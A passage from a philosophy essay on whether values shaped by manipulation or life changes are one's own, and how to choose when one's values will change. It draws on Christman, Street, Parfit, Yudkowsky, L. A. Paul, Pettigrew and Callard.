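Beth's case is harder because we have to decide whether to ask the old Beth, who would have fought the dean's plan, or the new Beth, who thinks he did her a favour. The new Beth can reflect on her values as well as Ann can, and Ann's reflection is our standard for doing it properly, so Beth's approval doesn't come from any obvious fault in her reflection.

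If we ask people before they change, we get the right result for Beth but the wrong one for Lenman's Derek, who was a neo-Nazi when he was young and would have resisted becoming decent. Christman could say that the young Derek was in no state to reflect, but he may have been, since some young fanatics read and argue all day. If we ask people after they change, Derek passes the test, but so does Beth, who should fail it.

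Christman might reply that the brainwashers did inhibit Beth's reflection, because they took away the values she would have needed to object. But Derek has also lost the values he would have needed to object to becoming decent. The relevant difference is how they lost their old values. Derek might have met people he had despised, noticed that what he had read about them was false, and felt ashamed. At each point he had a reason he could recognise. Nothing that happened to Beth was a reason for her to care less about her friends. So the test needs a description of the process itself, as well as somebody's approval of it.

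Christman later changed the condition in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), asking whether a person would feel alienated from an attitude if she reflected on it repeatedly, in a variety of circumstances and in light of its history. This handles Derek's case better, since he wouldn't feel alienated from his decency. But a thorough enough brainwashing would keep Beth from feeling alienated from her values, however often she reflected on them.

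Perhaps, then, we shouldn't look for a single verdict on whether Beth's values are hers. Suppose she finds a file that describes the whole procedure. Frankfurt seems right that she can't just disown her love of philosophy, because it is what she now cares about and she has no other standpoint from which to reject it. Mele also seems right that she isn't in Ann's position. Ann's satisfaction with her life is some evidence that it suits her, since she has had years to notice if it didn't. Beth's satisfaction, like the cult recruit's approval, is much weaker evidence, because she would have been equally enthusiastic about accountancy if the dean had chosen that for her instead.

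So Beth, unlike Ann, has a good reason to investigate. She could read her old diaries, spend a week with the friends she dropped, and see whether any of it appeals to her. She might decide to keep her new life and return to parts of her old one. If she tries all this and still loves nothing but philosophy, it is hard to see what she would gain by giving it up. She would still have reason to do philosophy, even though the dean had seriously wronged her.

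### Which facts about origin count

The same history can matter for one value and be irrelevant to another. Suppose Harriet learns that the girl next door grew up hearing that helping a rival is generous, not soft. If Harriet's own view is partly a prediction that people who help rivals get taken advantage of, she should be less sure of it, because the girl's parents were in as good a position to know as Harriet's father was. She should also be less sure that helping is contemptible, if there are facts about what deserves contempt. But if her father just passed on his love of winning, she has learned only that she might have loved something else. She might also have had a different native language, and she doesn't think less of her own for that.

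Suppose she learns instead that her father formed his opinion after a business partner cheated him, and then applied it to everyone he met. This is a stronger reason for doubt, because he would probably have drawn the same conclusion even if most people were trustworthy. She can see this without first deciding whether he was right about rivals. It would also count against her view if he had punished her whenever she questioned it. Her never having found a fault in it would then be poor evidence that it has none, for the same reason that Beth's satisfaction is poor evidence about her life.

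These discoveries take away a reason Harriet had for trusting the value, but they don't prove that the value is bad. A bitter man can be right about his rivals, and a dean might accidentally give somebody a better life. Harriet then has to see whether she has other reasons for trusting the value.

Her concern for fairness has a history too. She may have it because her mother told her to be nice, and her mother may have been no more thoughtful than her father. If an accidental origin discredited a motive, Harriet would have to give up her fairness along with her malice, and she would have nothing left to say about the slides. But her malice has a more specific problem, which is that it began as resentment of a girl at school whom her colleague has never met.

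## Judging and revising values from within

When Harriet objects that her malice began with a girl her colleague has never met, she relies on another of her values, that nobody should suffer for what someone else did. If she questioned that value too, she would have to judge it by yet another. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, Adrian Piper thinks this is a serious problem for followers of Hume, because on their view people can't rationally criticise or justify the ends they happen to have, let alone revise them in light of a different idea of what is good. If Piper is right, then on the Humean view Harriet can learn that she has chosen bad means to her ends, but never that one of the ends is mistaken.

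### Neurath's boat

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher of the early twentieth century, compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea because they can't put it in dry dock and start over. To replace a rotten plank, they have to stand on other planks, and later they can stand on the new one while they replace those. Given enough time, they might replace every plank while keeping the ship afloat.

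Neurath was writing about science, but philosophers often use his picture for ethics. Harriet can question her father's lesson about rivals while relying on her sense of fairness, and question her sense of fairness another day while relying on her affection for her friends. She doesn't have to exempt any value from criticism or treat any as the foundation of the rest. She only has to avoid giving them all up at once, because she would then have no basis for deciding which to take back. This answers part of Piper's charge, because Harriet may be able to test each of her ends even though she can't test them all together.

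The ship comparison also makes three assumptions that may not hold for values. First, the sailors can tell that a plank is rotten because water comes in, whatever they believe about it. Bad values don't obviously produce such a sign, and a man with cruel values may live comfortably to ninety. Second, the sailors agree that a plank is for keeping the sea out, whereas Harriet has to use her values to decide what a good value would do for her. Third, the ship must have been fairly sound when it left port, because if every plank is rotten, the sailors have nothing sound to stand on while they make repairs.

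Street uses a similar point against realists, who believe in truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. She says that reflection always tests some evaluative judgements against others, together with ordinary facts. So if evolution led people's original judgements away from the independent truth, it also distorted the judgements they use to reflect. She compares this to trying to purify contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

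### Street's constructivism

Street's own view, which she calls Humean constructivism, does not rely on an independent truth about value. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) explain that, for constructivists, claims about what we ought to do are true because of our practical commitments as agents. John Rawls used a limited version of this idea when he asked which principles of justice people would choose in a fair situation, taking it for granted that fairness mattered. Street wants an account of all reasons for action, so she can't take any particular value for granted.

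Street set out her account in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008). Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition, on which a fact is a reason for someone to do something if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. For Street, passing this test is what makes the fact a reason. Realists could use the same test, but they would regard it as a fallible way of detecting reasons that already existed.

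On Street's view, people can be wrong about their reasons. Harriet might think she has no reason to mention the error in the slides, when her other judgements and the facts together imply that she has one. She would then be wrong by her own standards, because the test is what her present judgements commit her to, not what she would want if she were vastly more intelligent.

Street still has to say what counts as scrutiny without simply assuming a value, such as that values ought to be consistent. She answers that some standards are part of what it is to judge that one has a reason. Suppose a woman says she has decisive reason to be in Rome tonight, and she knows that she can get there only by flying. If she adds, with all this clearly in mind, that she has no reason whatever to fly, we would doubt that she really thinks she has reason to be in Rome. People fall short of such standards only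 when they haven't noticed something or have some fact wrong.

In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), Street argues that what counts as a reason for a person depends on the values they start with. Two people could begin with different values, reflect equally well, and end up with reasons to do opposite things. She denies that either could settle the matter by stepping back from all their values at once and asking whether to accept them. Without any values, nothing would make one answer better than another, just as nothing could settle whether a building is "taller" without something to compare it to.

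### A value that the others condemn

Street gives the example of a man who thinks that someone's belonging to an "out-group" is a reason to treat that person worse. On this view, his judgement is mistaken if it wouldn't be among his judgements in reflective equilibrium. Street doesn't describe how he would revise it, but the revision might go as follows.

Walter hires bricklayers, and he takes applicants from across the river less seriously. At first he says they do poor work, but then he checks his records and finds that their walls have lasted as well as anyone's. If he had wanted only good walls, this would have changed his mind. But he still thinks these applicants deserve less consideration, so he has been treating where a man comes from as a reason in itself.

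Walter also believes that you should judge a tradesman by his work. He has believed this since he was nineteen, when a foreman in the city turned him away because of his accent. He thinks the foreman wronged him, and he still tells the story to apprentices. But Walter treats the river as the foreman treated his accent, as a reason to judge a tradesman by something other than his work.

He could restore consistency by deciding that the foreman had done nothing wrong, but he would then have to give up his belief about tradesmen, stop telling his apprentices to live by it, and regard thirty years of anger as a misunderstanding. Or he could decide that it's fair to judge people by which side of the river they come from, but not by their accent. But Walter despises people who change the rules to suit themselves, and the only defense he can think of for this exception is that it suits him. So he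 gives up his view about people from across the river. Nobody had to show him a truth about value that was independent of his attitudes, and he can say that he was wrong before, not just that he has changed.

The revision depends on how much else Walter cares about. If nobody had ever turned him away, and he had no particular view about how to judge tradesmen, he might have noticed a slight tension and kept his prejudice. Street would then have to say that keeping it might have been no mistake for him.

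The definition also gives no clear answer when two values count equally against each other. Suppose a woman has only two values, loyalty and fairness, and each implies that the other is worthless. Neither would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of the other, so strictly speaking she would have no reasons at all. It seems better to give priority to the value she holds more firmly, or the one that fits more of her other judgements. But any explanation of why firmness or fit should decide may well depend on a value. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, argues that Street's theory can't do without substantive assumptions about what matters, and that it is a kind of relativism. Street could accept the label, since she openly makes reasons relative to a person's starting point. The charge about substantive assumptions is more serious, because if consistency alone doesn't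 determine which value to revise, the theory may sometimes have to leave the answer open.

### Caligula

Walter had enough decent values to condemn his prejudice. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined someone who doesn't, an "ideally coherent Caligula" named after the cruel Roman emperor. This Caligula values torturing people for its own sake. He knows all the facts, including what it is like for his victims, and nothing else he values counts against it. Street accepts that such a person could exist. On her view, as Guardo notes, a person's reasons depend on what he values, so Caligula would have a reason to do something if it would cause agony.

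Many people think this refutes the view. Part of Street's reply is that a coherent Caligula would have to meet very strict conditions, which probably no human being has ever met. The historical emperor presumably wanted to be admired, feared being murdered and was fond of somebody, and his cruelty would have conflicted with some of this. But the objection is about what would be true if a coherent Caligula did exist. Critics think he would have a reason to stop being cruel, and Street says he wouldn't.

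Street also asks us to imagine him in detail. He can't feel gratitude, shame or affection in the usual way, since these would give him grounds to condemn what he does. He would also have to regard the torture of his own sister as a good thing. Imagined this way, he seems less like a wicked man than like an alien, and Street thinks it is less shocking to say that such a creature has reason to do what it does.

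This is partly right. When we call a tyrant mistaken, we may be thinking of actual tyrants, who have usually deceived themselves about many things. But imagining Caligula in more detail doesn't change what he does to people. Someone who thinks a child's agony is a reason for anybody to stop hurting her will think so whether the torturer is human or from another planet.

Street's remaining reply is that Caligula's reason to torture people gives nobody else a reason to let him. The rest of us have excellent reasons to lock him up. This also answers the worry that, on her view, cruelty would become acceptable if everyone came to enjoy it. When Harriet imagines such a world, she judges it by the values she has now, not the ones she would have if she lived there. She can therefore say it would be a terrible place, though she can't say that the people in it are overlooking a reason of their own.

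According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantians locate the reasons for being moral in our nature as rational agents rather than in our interests or desires, so moral obligations bind every rational being. If Korsgaard is right that anyone who acts for reasons must value humanity, then Gibbard's coherent Caligula is as impossible as a round square. Street denies that any particular values follow just from valuing something. Since the last steps of Korsgaard's argument are doubtful, Street's position seems stronger so far.

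A constructivist might look for values that any social creature must have. Caligula needs guards who keep their word and cooks who don't poison him, so perhaps he has to care about trust. But he could care about trust with his guards and cooks but not his prisoners, and an emperor powerful enough to need nobody wouldn't have to care about it at all.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Caligula treats his victims so monstrously that it is hard to judge whether he is irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who harms only himself. He cares in the normal way about his future pleasures and pains, except that he never cares about any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

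Parfit thought the man's attitude was plainly irrational, because a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued more generally that we all have a reason to avoid future agony because of what agony is like, whether or not we now care about it. He thought we could recognise such truths much as we recognise truths of arithmetic. On his view, the man's attitude is irrational even if it conflicts with none of his other values.

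Street answered in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She distinguishes two ways of understanding the case, as the philosopher Richard Chappell explains in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In the first, the man is indifferent only to future Tuesdays, so his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets it. His Monday self might have to hide the telephone to stop his Tuesday self from cancelling. This is bizarre, but it looks more like a quarrel between two people than one person's error of reasoning.

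Alternatively, he may not mind the pain even while he has it. Street's discussion of pain elsewhere suggests how to understand this case. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes her enjoy the sensation. She could sensibly count losing the sensation as a small drawback of healing, though she would still let the leg heal because she needs to walk. Street concludes that, other reasons aside, a sensation gives us a reason to stop it only when we dislike it. If the man with the Tuesday operation feels all the pain but doesn't mind it, he isn't suffering in the ordinary sense, and he was right to choose Tuesday.

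Realists can object that these examples depend on how we define pain. Street replies with a dilemma. If pain is just a kind of sensation, people could enjoy it, and it is hard to see why it would then be bad. If pain is by definition a sensation that the creature feeling it wants to stop, its badness depends on the creature's attitude. Parfit could accept the second option and still say that the man has a reason on Monday to avoid what he will hate on Tuesday. The dilemma shows that agony is bad partly because of how the sufferer feels about it, but it doesn't show that his attitude on another day can cancel his reason to avoid it.

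Chappell argues for a third way of understanding the case. The hardest version for Street seems to be a man who screams through the operation, hates all of it, and still thinks on Tuesday afternoon that he chose sensibly. He really suffers, but he feels no conflict about having booked the operation. Street can point out that marathon runners also hate the last few miles without regretting that they entered. But a runner gets something in return for the pain, whereas this man gets only a slightly easier Wednesday.

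As Street predicts, the more we fill in the life of Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, the less we can find that he would recognise as a mistake. Suppose we object that he draws an arbitrary line. If he flew from Auckland to Los Angeles on a Tuesday, he would cross the International Date Line and live through much of Tuesday twice, so he would have to decide whether both count. If he were like most people, the question would embarrass him and make him suspect that he had no good reason to treat Tuesdays differently. His indifference would then fail by his own standards. But Parfit's man isn't embarrassed and has an answer, perhaps that both Tuesdays count, so he books an operation for each.

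The man does become odder as we add detail, though, and his pain on Tuesdays is as bad as ever. Parfit's followers can say that we have now imagined him as fully as we can, and that he still has a reason to avoid the agony. Street's supporters can say that we are imagining ourselves on the operating table and bringing our own horror to the example. Neither side can prove its case by adding detail, because they disagree about whether a person's indifference can be a mistake when nothing else he cares about counts against it.

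### Whether the test is circular

Harriet uses her own values to assess those values, which seems circular. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses the same problem with beliefs. He expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has. If someone asks why he expects the future to be like the past, he can only say that this expectation has worked so far, which assumes what he was asked to justify.

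Yudkowsky doesn't think evidence alone can solve the problem, because people who start with different assumptions will reach different conclusions from it. Suppose you draw nine balls from an urn, and three are red and six white. If you thought at the start that any proportion of red was equally likely, and the proportion stays fixed, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If you knew that the urn began with ten balls of each colour and you haven't put any back, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the chance is 7/11. He also imagines creatures who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing, but they take their past failures as a reason to expect success next time.

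He responds by using his brain to keep asking whether his brain is trustworthy, which he distinguishes from declaring some assumption off limits. He looks at how his reasoning came about and where it goes wrong. If a principle does badly, he changes it and uses the improved version to look again. Like everyone else, he can't step outside his mind to do this. Even if he decided to trust a computer instead, he would have made that decision with his own mind.

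He says people who lose their religion also do it from inside, without first setting aside everything they believe. They notice that their prayers go unanswered, or that the story of creation doesn't make sense on its own terms. Walter lost his prejudice in much the same way.

Yudkowsky doesn't accept every circular argument. He imagines a sheet of paper that says that everything on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. We reject it because we can't explain how anyone could have got the right weight by writing that. We can explain how a brain might be roughly right about the world, since natural selection would soon have removed animals that expected the future to be unlike the past. This explanation uses the reasoning it supports, but we would have had grounds to doubt that reasoning if we had discovered that our brains developed in a way that had nothing to do with how the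 world works.

Yudkowsky's argument that there is no alternative to using your own judgment applies to values as well as beliefs. If Harriet lets a priest make her moral decisions, she still needs a reason to choose this priest. The argument from natural selection is harder to apply to values, because animals with mistaken values may still have many offspring. Street's Darwinian dilemma starts from this point. Yudkowsky also writes that the point of examining yourself is to win, and that getting as close to the truth as possible serves that purpose. But someone examining her values hasn't yet settled what winning would be.

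Having only our own minds to judge with also doesn't show that they judge well. Caligula could say that he examined his values with the only mind he had. Yudkowsky raises the worry that most randomly generated minds would be wrong even after making themselves coherent, and he answers that natural selection didn't generate ours at random. That is a fair defence of expecting the sun to rise, but it wouldn't reassure someone who suspects that she values the wrong things. He also gives no exact rule for telling a respectable loop from the sheet of paper, though he thinks common sense can usually do it.

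A circular test is worthless if nothing could fail it. The sheet of paper can't fail its own test, but Walter's view about the river did fail his, so passing a test like Walter's means something. Passing means much less when someone judges her whole set of values by that same set, because a whole set can so easily approve of itself. How much that matters depends on the dispute between Street and the realists. Street denies that there is anything further for the whole set to get right. If the realists are right that there is, Harriet could pass every test she can devise and still be wrong.

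### Who can be reached

On the morning of the presentation, Harriet could criticize her own reasons in this way, using only standards she already accepts. She has told herself that it isn't her place to correct a colleague's slides, but she remembers correcting two other people's last month without thinking it was out of place. So she has no such principle, and when she looks for another reason to keep quiet, she finds only the malice she already disowns. She may also find that she was wrong to think he would resent the correction, since he thanked her for one in the spring.

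It might not stop her from feeling malicious, and it would have no effect on Caligula. To argue someone out of a value, we need a premise he accepts. Yudkowsky says you can't explain an argument to a rock, because a listener must already be able to reason. Similarly, a listener who cares about nothing that torture damages can follow every step of an argument against it and find no reason to stop torturing people. Others can restrain, frighten or pay him, and they may be right to, but this won't show him that he was wrong by his own standards.

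People can be too quick to decide that someone is like Caligula, though. An applicant from across the river whom Walter turned down would have had little reason to think there was anything in Walter to appeal to, because he didn't know about the foreman in the city.

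## Deciding now when your values will change

Walter didn't expect to change his mind about people from across the river, but sometimes a person can see that her values will probably change, and she has to decide whether to prevent it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self" and not as him.

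By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document. He is sober and in good health, and he says he releases her from her promise.

### The young man and the older one

The young man can say that he has to act on what he now believes. He thinks the peasants ought to have the land, and the possibility that he will change his mind is no evidence that he is wrong. Parfit uses Thomas Nagel's example of a man who values risk, spontaneity and strong emotions but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he gave those future values as much weight as his present ones, he might have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass him later. He would be treating his ideals like a taste for sweet wine that he expects to lose. Parfit thinks nobody who believes that some ideals are better justified than others can do this.

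The young man might defer to his older self if he expected to grow wiser. But as Parfit points out, if he already believes that some particular later view will be better justified than his own, he has in effect changed his mind. He may also expect his judgment to get worse. Parfit remarks that many poets make worse and worse choices in each new edition of their selected poems. So the young man can't decide what to do by predicting that his values will change unless he also has some idea of why they will.

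The older man can say that he is the one who has to live without the land. He can add that most of us think a person of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him, even if they also promised not to let him release them. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

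The older man might also ask why he would have been more likely to be right at twenty-five than at fifty. Parfit takes this question seriously, but he thinks the same reasoning applies to other people. If the young man must give equal weight to his older self's values because that self is as likely to be right, he must do the same for everyone else who is as likely to be right, which presumably includes some of the peasants.

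Parfit suggests that the wife may reasonably refuse. On his view, a person's survival consists in connections such as memories and intentions, which weaken over the years. She can therefore think of the young man she married as an earlier self of her husband who no longer exists and can't release her from her promise any more than a dead man could.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit also thinks a promise binds only the self who makes it. If so, the young man couldn't sign away land that a later self would inherit. The wife has also lived through those twenty years, so she may no longer be the self who promised. Beck adds that if her husband's loss of his ideals is like a death, then she is his widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

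Parfit could reply that the document makes a gift, not a promise, although it is odd to give away land one doesn't yet own. Beck's other point is harder to answer. The older man has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, projects and character traits, and his wife made her promise to the whole man. The idea of successive selves may describe her feelings accurately without settling whether she should consent.

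The Russian's wife could begin by asking whether his values have really changed. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Bill, who has always valued facing death without religion but is so frightened on his deathbed that he wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill still has his old values and that terror is stopping him from acting on them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after standing in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* every day of a trip to the Vatican. When a car accident on the way home leaves her dying and she asks for a priest, she is acting on her own values. If the Russian still believes that the peasants should have the land but can't bear to lose the house, he is like Bill, and his wife can refuse on the basis of his own values. But if he is like Brenda, his wife has to choose between his old values and his new ones.

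### Choices whose results nobody can imagine beforehand

The young Russian knows what he is afraid of becoming, but L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often make choices without knowing what they might become. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article of the same name, an experience is transformative in Paul's sense if it teaches a person what something is like, which she couldn't have learned any other way, and also changes her core preferences or goals. Paul's main example is becoming a parent.

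On the usual theory of rational choice, a woman deciding whether to have a child should estimate how likely each outcome is and how good it would be for her, then choose the option that does best on average. Paul thinks she can't estimate how good it would be, because that depends largely on what being a parent is like, which she won't know until she is one. Even if she did know, having a child might change how she judged it. She may now prize long evenings with friends and later hardly miss them. She could decide by her present preferences and ignore the person who will live with the result, or she could rely on the preferences of a parent, which she will have only if she has the child.

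Several philosophers reply that people can know more than Paul allows. Harman argues that someone who has brought up a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what it is like. Paul answers that if such a person knows enough, becoming a parent isn't transformative for her. This answer is consistent, but the argument then applies to fewer people. Amy Kind thinks imagination comes in degrees, so someone who can picture babysitting can gradually work up to picturing parenthood. That seems less plausible for someone born deaf who wonders what hearing would be like.

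A person may also be able to know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It would be rational to look. Paul replies that in a decision as personal as having a child, people want to choose authentically, by values they themselves have assigned to the outcomes rather than by other people's reports.

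Relying on other people's reports doesn't require adopting their values, though. A woman can ask friends with children how often they sleep through the night, then decide for herself how much sleep matters. A better reason for caution is that she may not know which reports apply to her. Sarah Moss gives the example of childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't conclude that she has an even chance of finding childbirth miraculous. With parenthood, she may not even know which differences between people affect how they experience it.

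Paul proposes choosing for the sake of discovery, which she calls revelation. The woman should ask whether she wants to find out what it is like to be a parent and who she would become. She can answer this from her present preferences, without guessing what she would find. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul as saying that even choices that bring hardship "are not without revelation".

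But then almost any drastic choice has something in its favour. Going to prison would teach the woman what prison is like, and the young Russian would learn something from becoming a cynical landlord. If she is choosing between having a child and entering a convent, either would be a revelation. Agnes Callard objects that Paul gives no way to value one revelation over another. The proposal also leaves out the child, who might be dismayed to hear that his mother had him out of curiosity. Paul might answer that this is a moral objection, which would apply equally to a woman who had a child purely out of self-interest. That is fair, but it suggests curiosity is at most one reason among several.

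Edna Ullmann-Margalit more cautiously advises making big changes gradually and keeping a way out, for instance by living with someone before marrying them. This works only where a trial is possible, which rules out decisions like having a child. Small steps can also add up to a transformation that no single step causes. Two people who start by having dinner together may be quite different after thirty years together.

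### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He had watched friends become parents and start to value time with their children more than time with the friends they used to see. He proposes that someone in his position should treat her selves at different times as a group and choose what is best for that group. Each self scores the options by its own values, and the person takes a weighted average of the scores.

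Pettigrew averages the values of a person's past, present and future selves, but not their beliefs. If Harriet's present beliefs are rational, they already take account of what she knows about her past and future beliefs. Her present values need not take account of her past and future values in this way. Pettigrew compares her to a person deciding for a group. The members could reasonably complain if that person used only her own values, but not if she used her own best estimate of the facts.

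Suppose Harriet is thinking of leaving her firm to become a nurse. She would give staying 8 out of 10 and leaving only 5, because she likes winning clients and dislikes hospitals. But she expects that if she stays, she will be rather bored in ten years and give her life a 6. If she leaves, she expects to become someone who loves nursing and gives it a 10. Ignoring her past selves and any uncertainty, the value of each option is

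$$V = w\,u_{\text{now}} + (1-w)\,u_{\text{later}}$$

where $w$ is the weight she gives to her present self.

| Option | Present self | Later self | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 6 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Leave | 5 | 10 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

If she gives her present self a weight of 0.6, she should stay. If she weights both selves equally, she should leave. The options tie when $w$ is 4/7, or about 0.57, so a small difference in the weights can change whether she should stay or leave.

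The result also depends on how sure Harriet is that she would like nursing. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she would hate it and give it a 1, her later self's expected score for leaving drops to 8.2. With equal weights, leaving then scores 6.6, and she should stay.

The scores also have to be comparable. If Harriet became more easily pleased as a nurse, so that a 10 from her later self meant only what a 9 means now, the options would tie at 7.0 under equal weights. Research on how disabled people judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult even within one life. Pettigrew proposes a way to put different selves' scores on a common scale, but it is an open question whether any method succeeds.

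Paul objects that this approach treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. Harriet wants to know whether to become a consultant or a nurse, not how to arrange a fair compromise between the two. Pettigrew can still say that she will have to live with the result, so she needs some way to take account of how she will then feel about it. But he can't tell her how much those future feelings should count without saying where the weights come from.

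### What could justify the weights

Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* notes that Pettigrew's theory puts no rational constraint on the weights except that they add up to one. Harriet could therefore make either choice rational by picking suitable weights. But Pettigrew does think some weights are more reasonable than others. He suggests, among other things, that she should give more weight to selves whose memories and values are closer to those of her present self.

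Parfit had argued for something similar. He thinks that if he will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years, he may rationally care less about the later one because he will be less closely connected to the man who suffers it, not because it is further away in time.

Burri tests the suggestion on one of Pettigrew's cases. Fernando can irrevocably commit part of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but he knows he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets when he retires. Pettigrew says that Fernando may give more weight to his present self and make the commitment. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who now wants the portraits and will later want to give to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable for her to favour her later values because they are morally better.

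This seems right, but it makes the sum less useful. To give more weight to the better values, Fernanda must first decide which values are better, and that decision may settle the matter without the sum. Closeness doesn't help with the Russian either. At twenty-five he is closest to his socialist self, and at fifty he is closest to the man who wants the land back. If each gives most weight to the self he is closest to, then under this rule the young man should sign the document and the older man should get out of it.

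Pettigrew thinks past selves can have a claim too. He imagines Roshni, whose dead grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni may surely let that hope count when she decides whether to go. In a parallel case, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician, but suddenly lost interest and now wants to study physics. She wouldn't have got her university place without the work her earlier selves did for the sake of music, so Pettigrew thinks she may give some weight to what they wanted.

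Roshni's grandmother died still hoping, whereas Blandine gave up her ambition, so the comparison is appealing but imperfect. If Blandine gave it up because she decided that expressing emotion in music wasn't worth doing, she has a good reason to ignore the old ambition. Parfit describes wanting above all to be a poet from the age of seven to twenty-four, then losing the desire without coming to think any less of poetry. Even so, most people would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems.

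Harriet can also care about her later self's welfare without giving any weight to that self's values. Parfit imagines a boy who starts smoking though he knows it may make him suffer greatly in fifty years. Parfit thinks the boy acts wrongly, because the boy does to his future self what it would be wrong to do to anyone else. That objection depends on the old man's suffering, whatever he will believe. Similarly, the young Russian can dismiss his older self's opinions about property and still make sure the older man has a house and enough to eat.

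### Working towards values one only partly grasps

The young Russian dreads the change he expects, and Harriet sees hers as something that would happen to her if she became a nurse. Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who deliberately try to acquire a value they don't yet have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one example is someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur but can't yet taste what connoisseurs taste. She can't give an expert's reasons for caring about wine. If she were learning only to impress her boss, she could explain her effort by pointing to something she already valued, but she wants to appreciate wine for its own sake.

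Callard says such a person acts on a proleptic reason, a provisional reason to pursue a good of which she has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp". She may have noticed that people she respects find something in a glass of wine that she misses. As she learns, she can replace this vague reason with better ones. Callard thinks many people become parents in much the same way. They spend months or years thinking and learning about it, and the apparent leap is one moment in a longer process.

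This explains how it can be rational to have values that one would change on reflection. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. But he wishes he valued frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he feels sure that he would if he spent more time with her. His values are reflectively unstable, and he has no reason to protect them. Unlike Gandhi when offered the pill, Giang expects a change he already half recognises as an improvement. He only needs to suppose that the later Giang will have a better sense of when to be serious, not that he will be happier.

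Ending up dissatisfied may even be a good outcome for an aspirant. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, has a novel in mind that meets her present standards. She knows that writing it would raise her standards, and she would then think the book poor and wish she hadn't written it. But if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. If she only wants a book she can be proud of, neither choice will give her one. But if she also wants to become a better judge of novels, her later disappointment would be a sign that she had become one.

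Callard's account leaves some risks in place. Someone drawn to a strict religious sect may feel that its members understand something she doesn't, when there may be nothing to understand. She can check as she goes by asking whether the wisdom she glimpsed has become any clearer, just as a student of wine who tastes nothing new after three years has a reason to stop. But the sect might teach her to treat her doubts as weakness, which would leave her unable to check.

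### Legitimate and illegitimate changes

Asking people afterwards whether they are glad isn't enough. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", policies such as automatic enrolment in a pension, which push people towards an option but leave them free to refuse it. They proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own judgement. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses Paul and Sunstein's objection that a person may approve of a nudge only because it changed her values. The dean could likewise cite Beth's approval to defend what he did to her.

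On a more promising test, a change in someone's values is legitimate to the extent that she could notice what was influencing her, question it, and resist or redirect it. Derek could pass this test when he gives up his neo-Nazi views, but Beth fails it. The test also applies to changes that don't replace an earlier value. For example, someone who has always thought of honesty as not telling lies may come to see that it also rules out misleading people with true statements, and she can usually trace the reasons that led her to this view.

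Small children can't do much of this, so we have to judge their education by whether they will be able to question what they were taught later. A school does well by this standard if it teaches its values along with the best objections to them, and badly if it punishes students for reading those objections.

The standard is less clear for adults in pleasant surroundings. Jennifer Morton points out that students may arrive at an elite university with no wish to preserve the privileges of the elite, and leave with an interest in protecting them. They have made friends and got used to a certain kind of life, without anyone deceiving them or stopping them from thinking. They could have asked at any point how that life was changing them, but most probably didn't. The test counts this as a partly legitimate change, which seems about right, and it suggests that they should ask that question now.

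Persuasion by argument usually passes the test. If a friend convinces Harriet to become a vegetarian by describing how farms treat pigs, Harriet can look up the facts and argue back. An advertiser who secretly works out when she is lonely and sends her messages at those times bypasses her judgement, even if everything in the messages is true. The novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists is harder to classify. A reader who knows its reputation can question what she reads and stop at any point, so the test may count her conversion as legitimate. But a change can be legitimate without being an improvement, so she may still sensibly avoid the novel if she expects it to make her worse.

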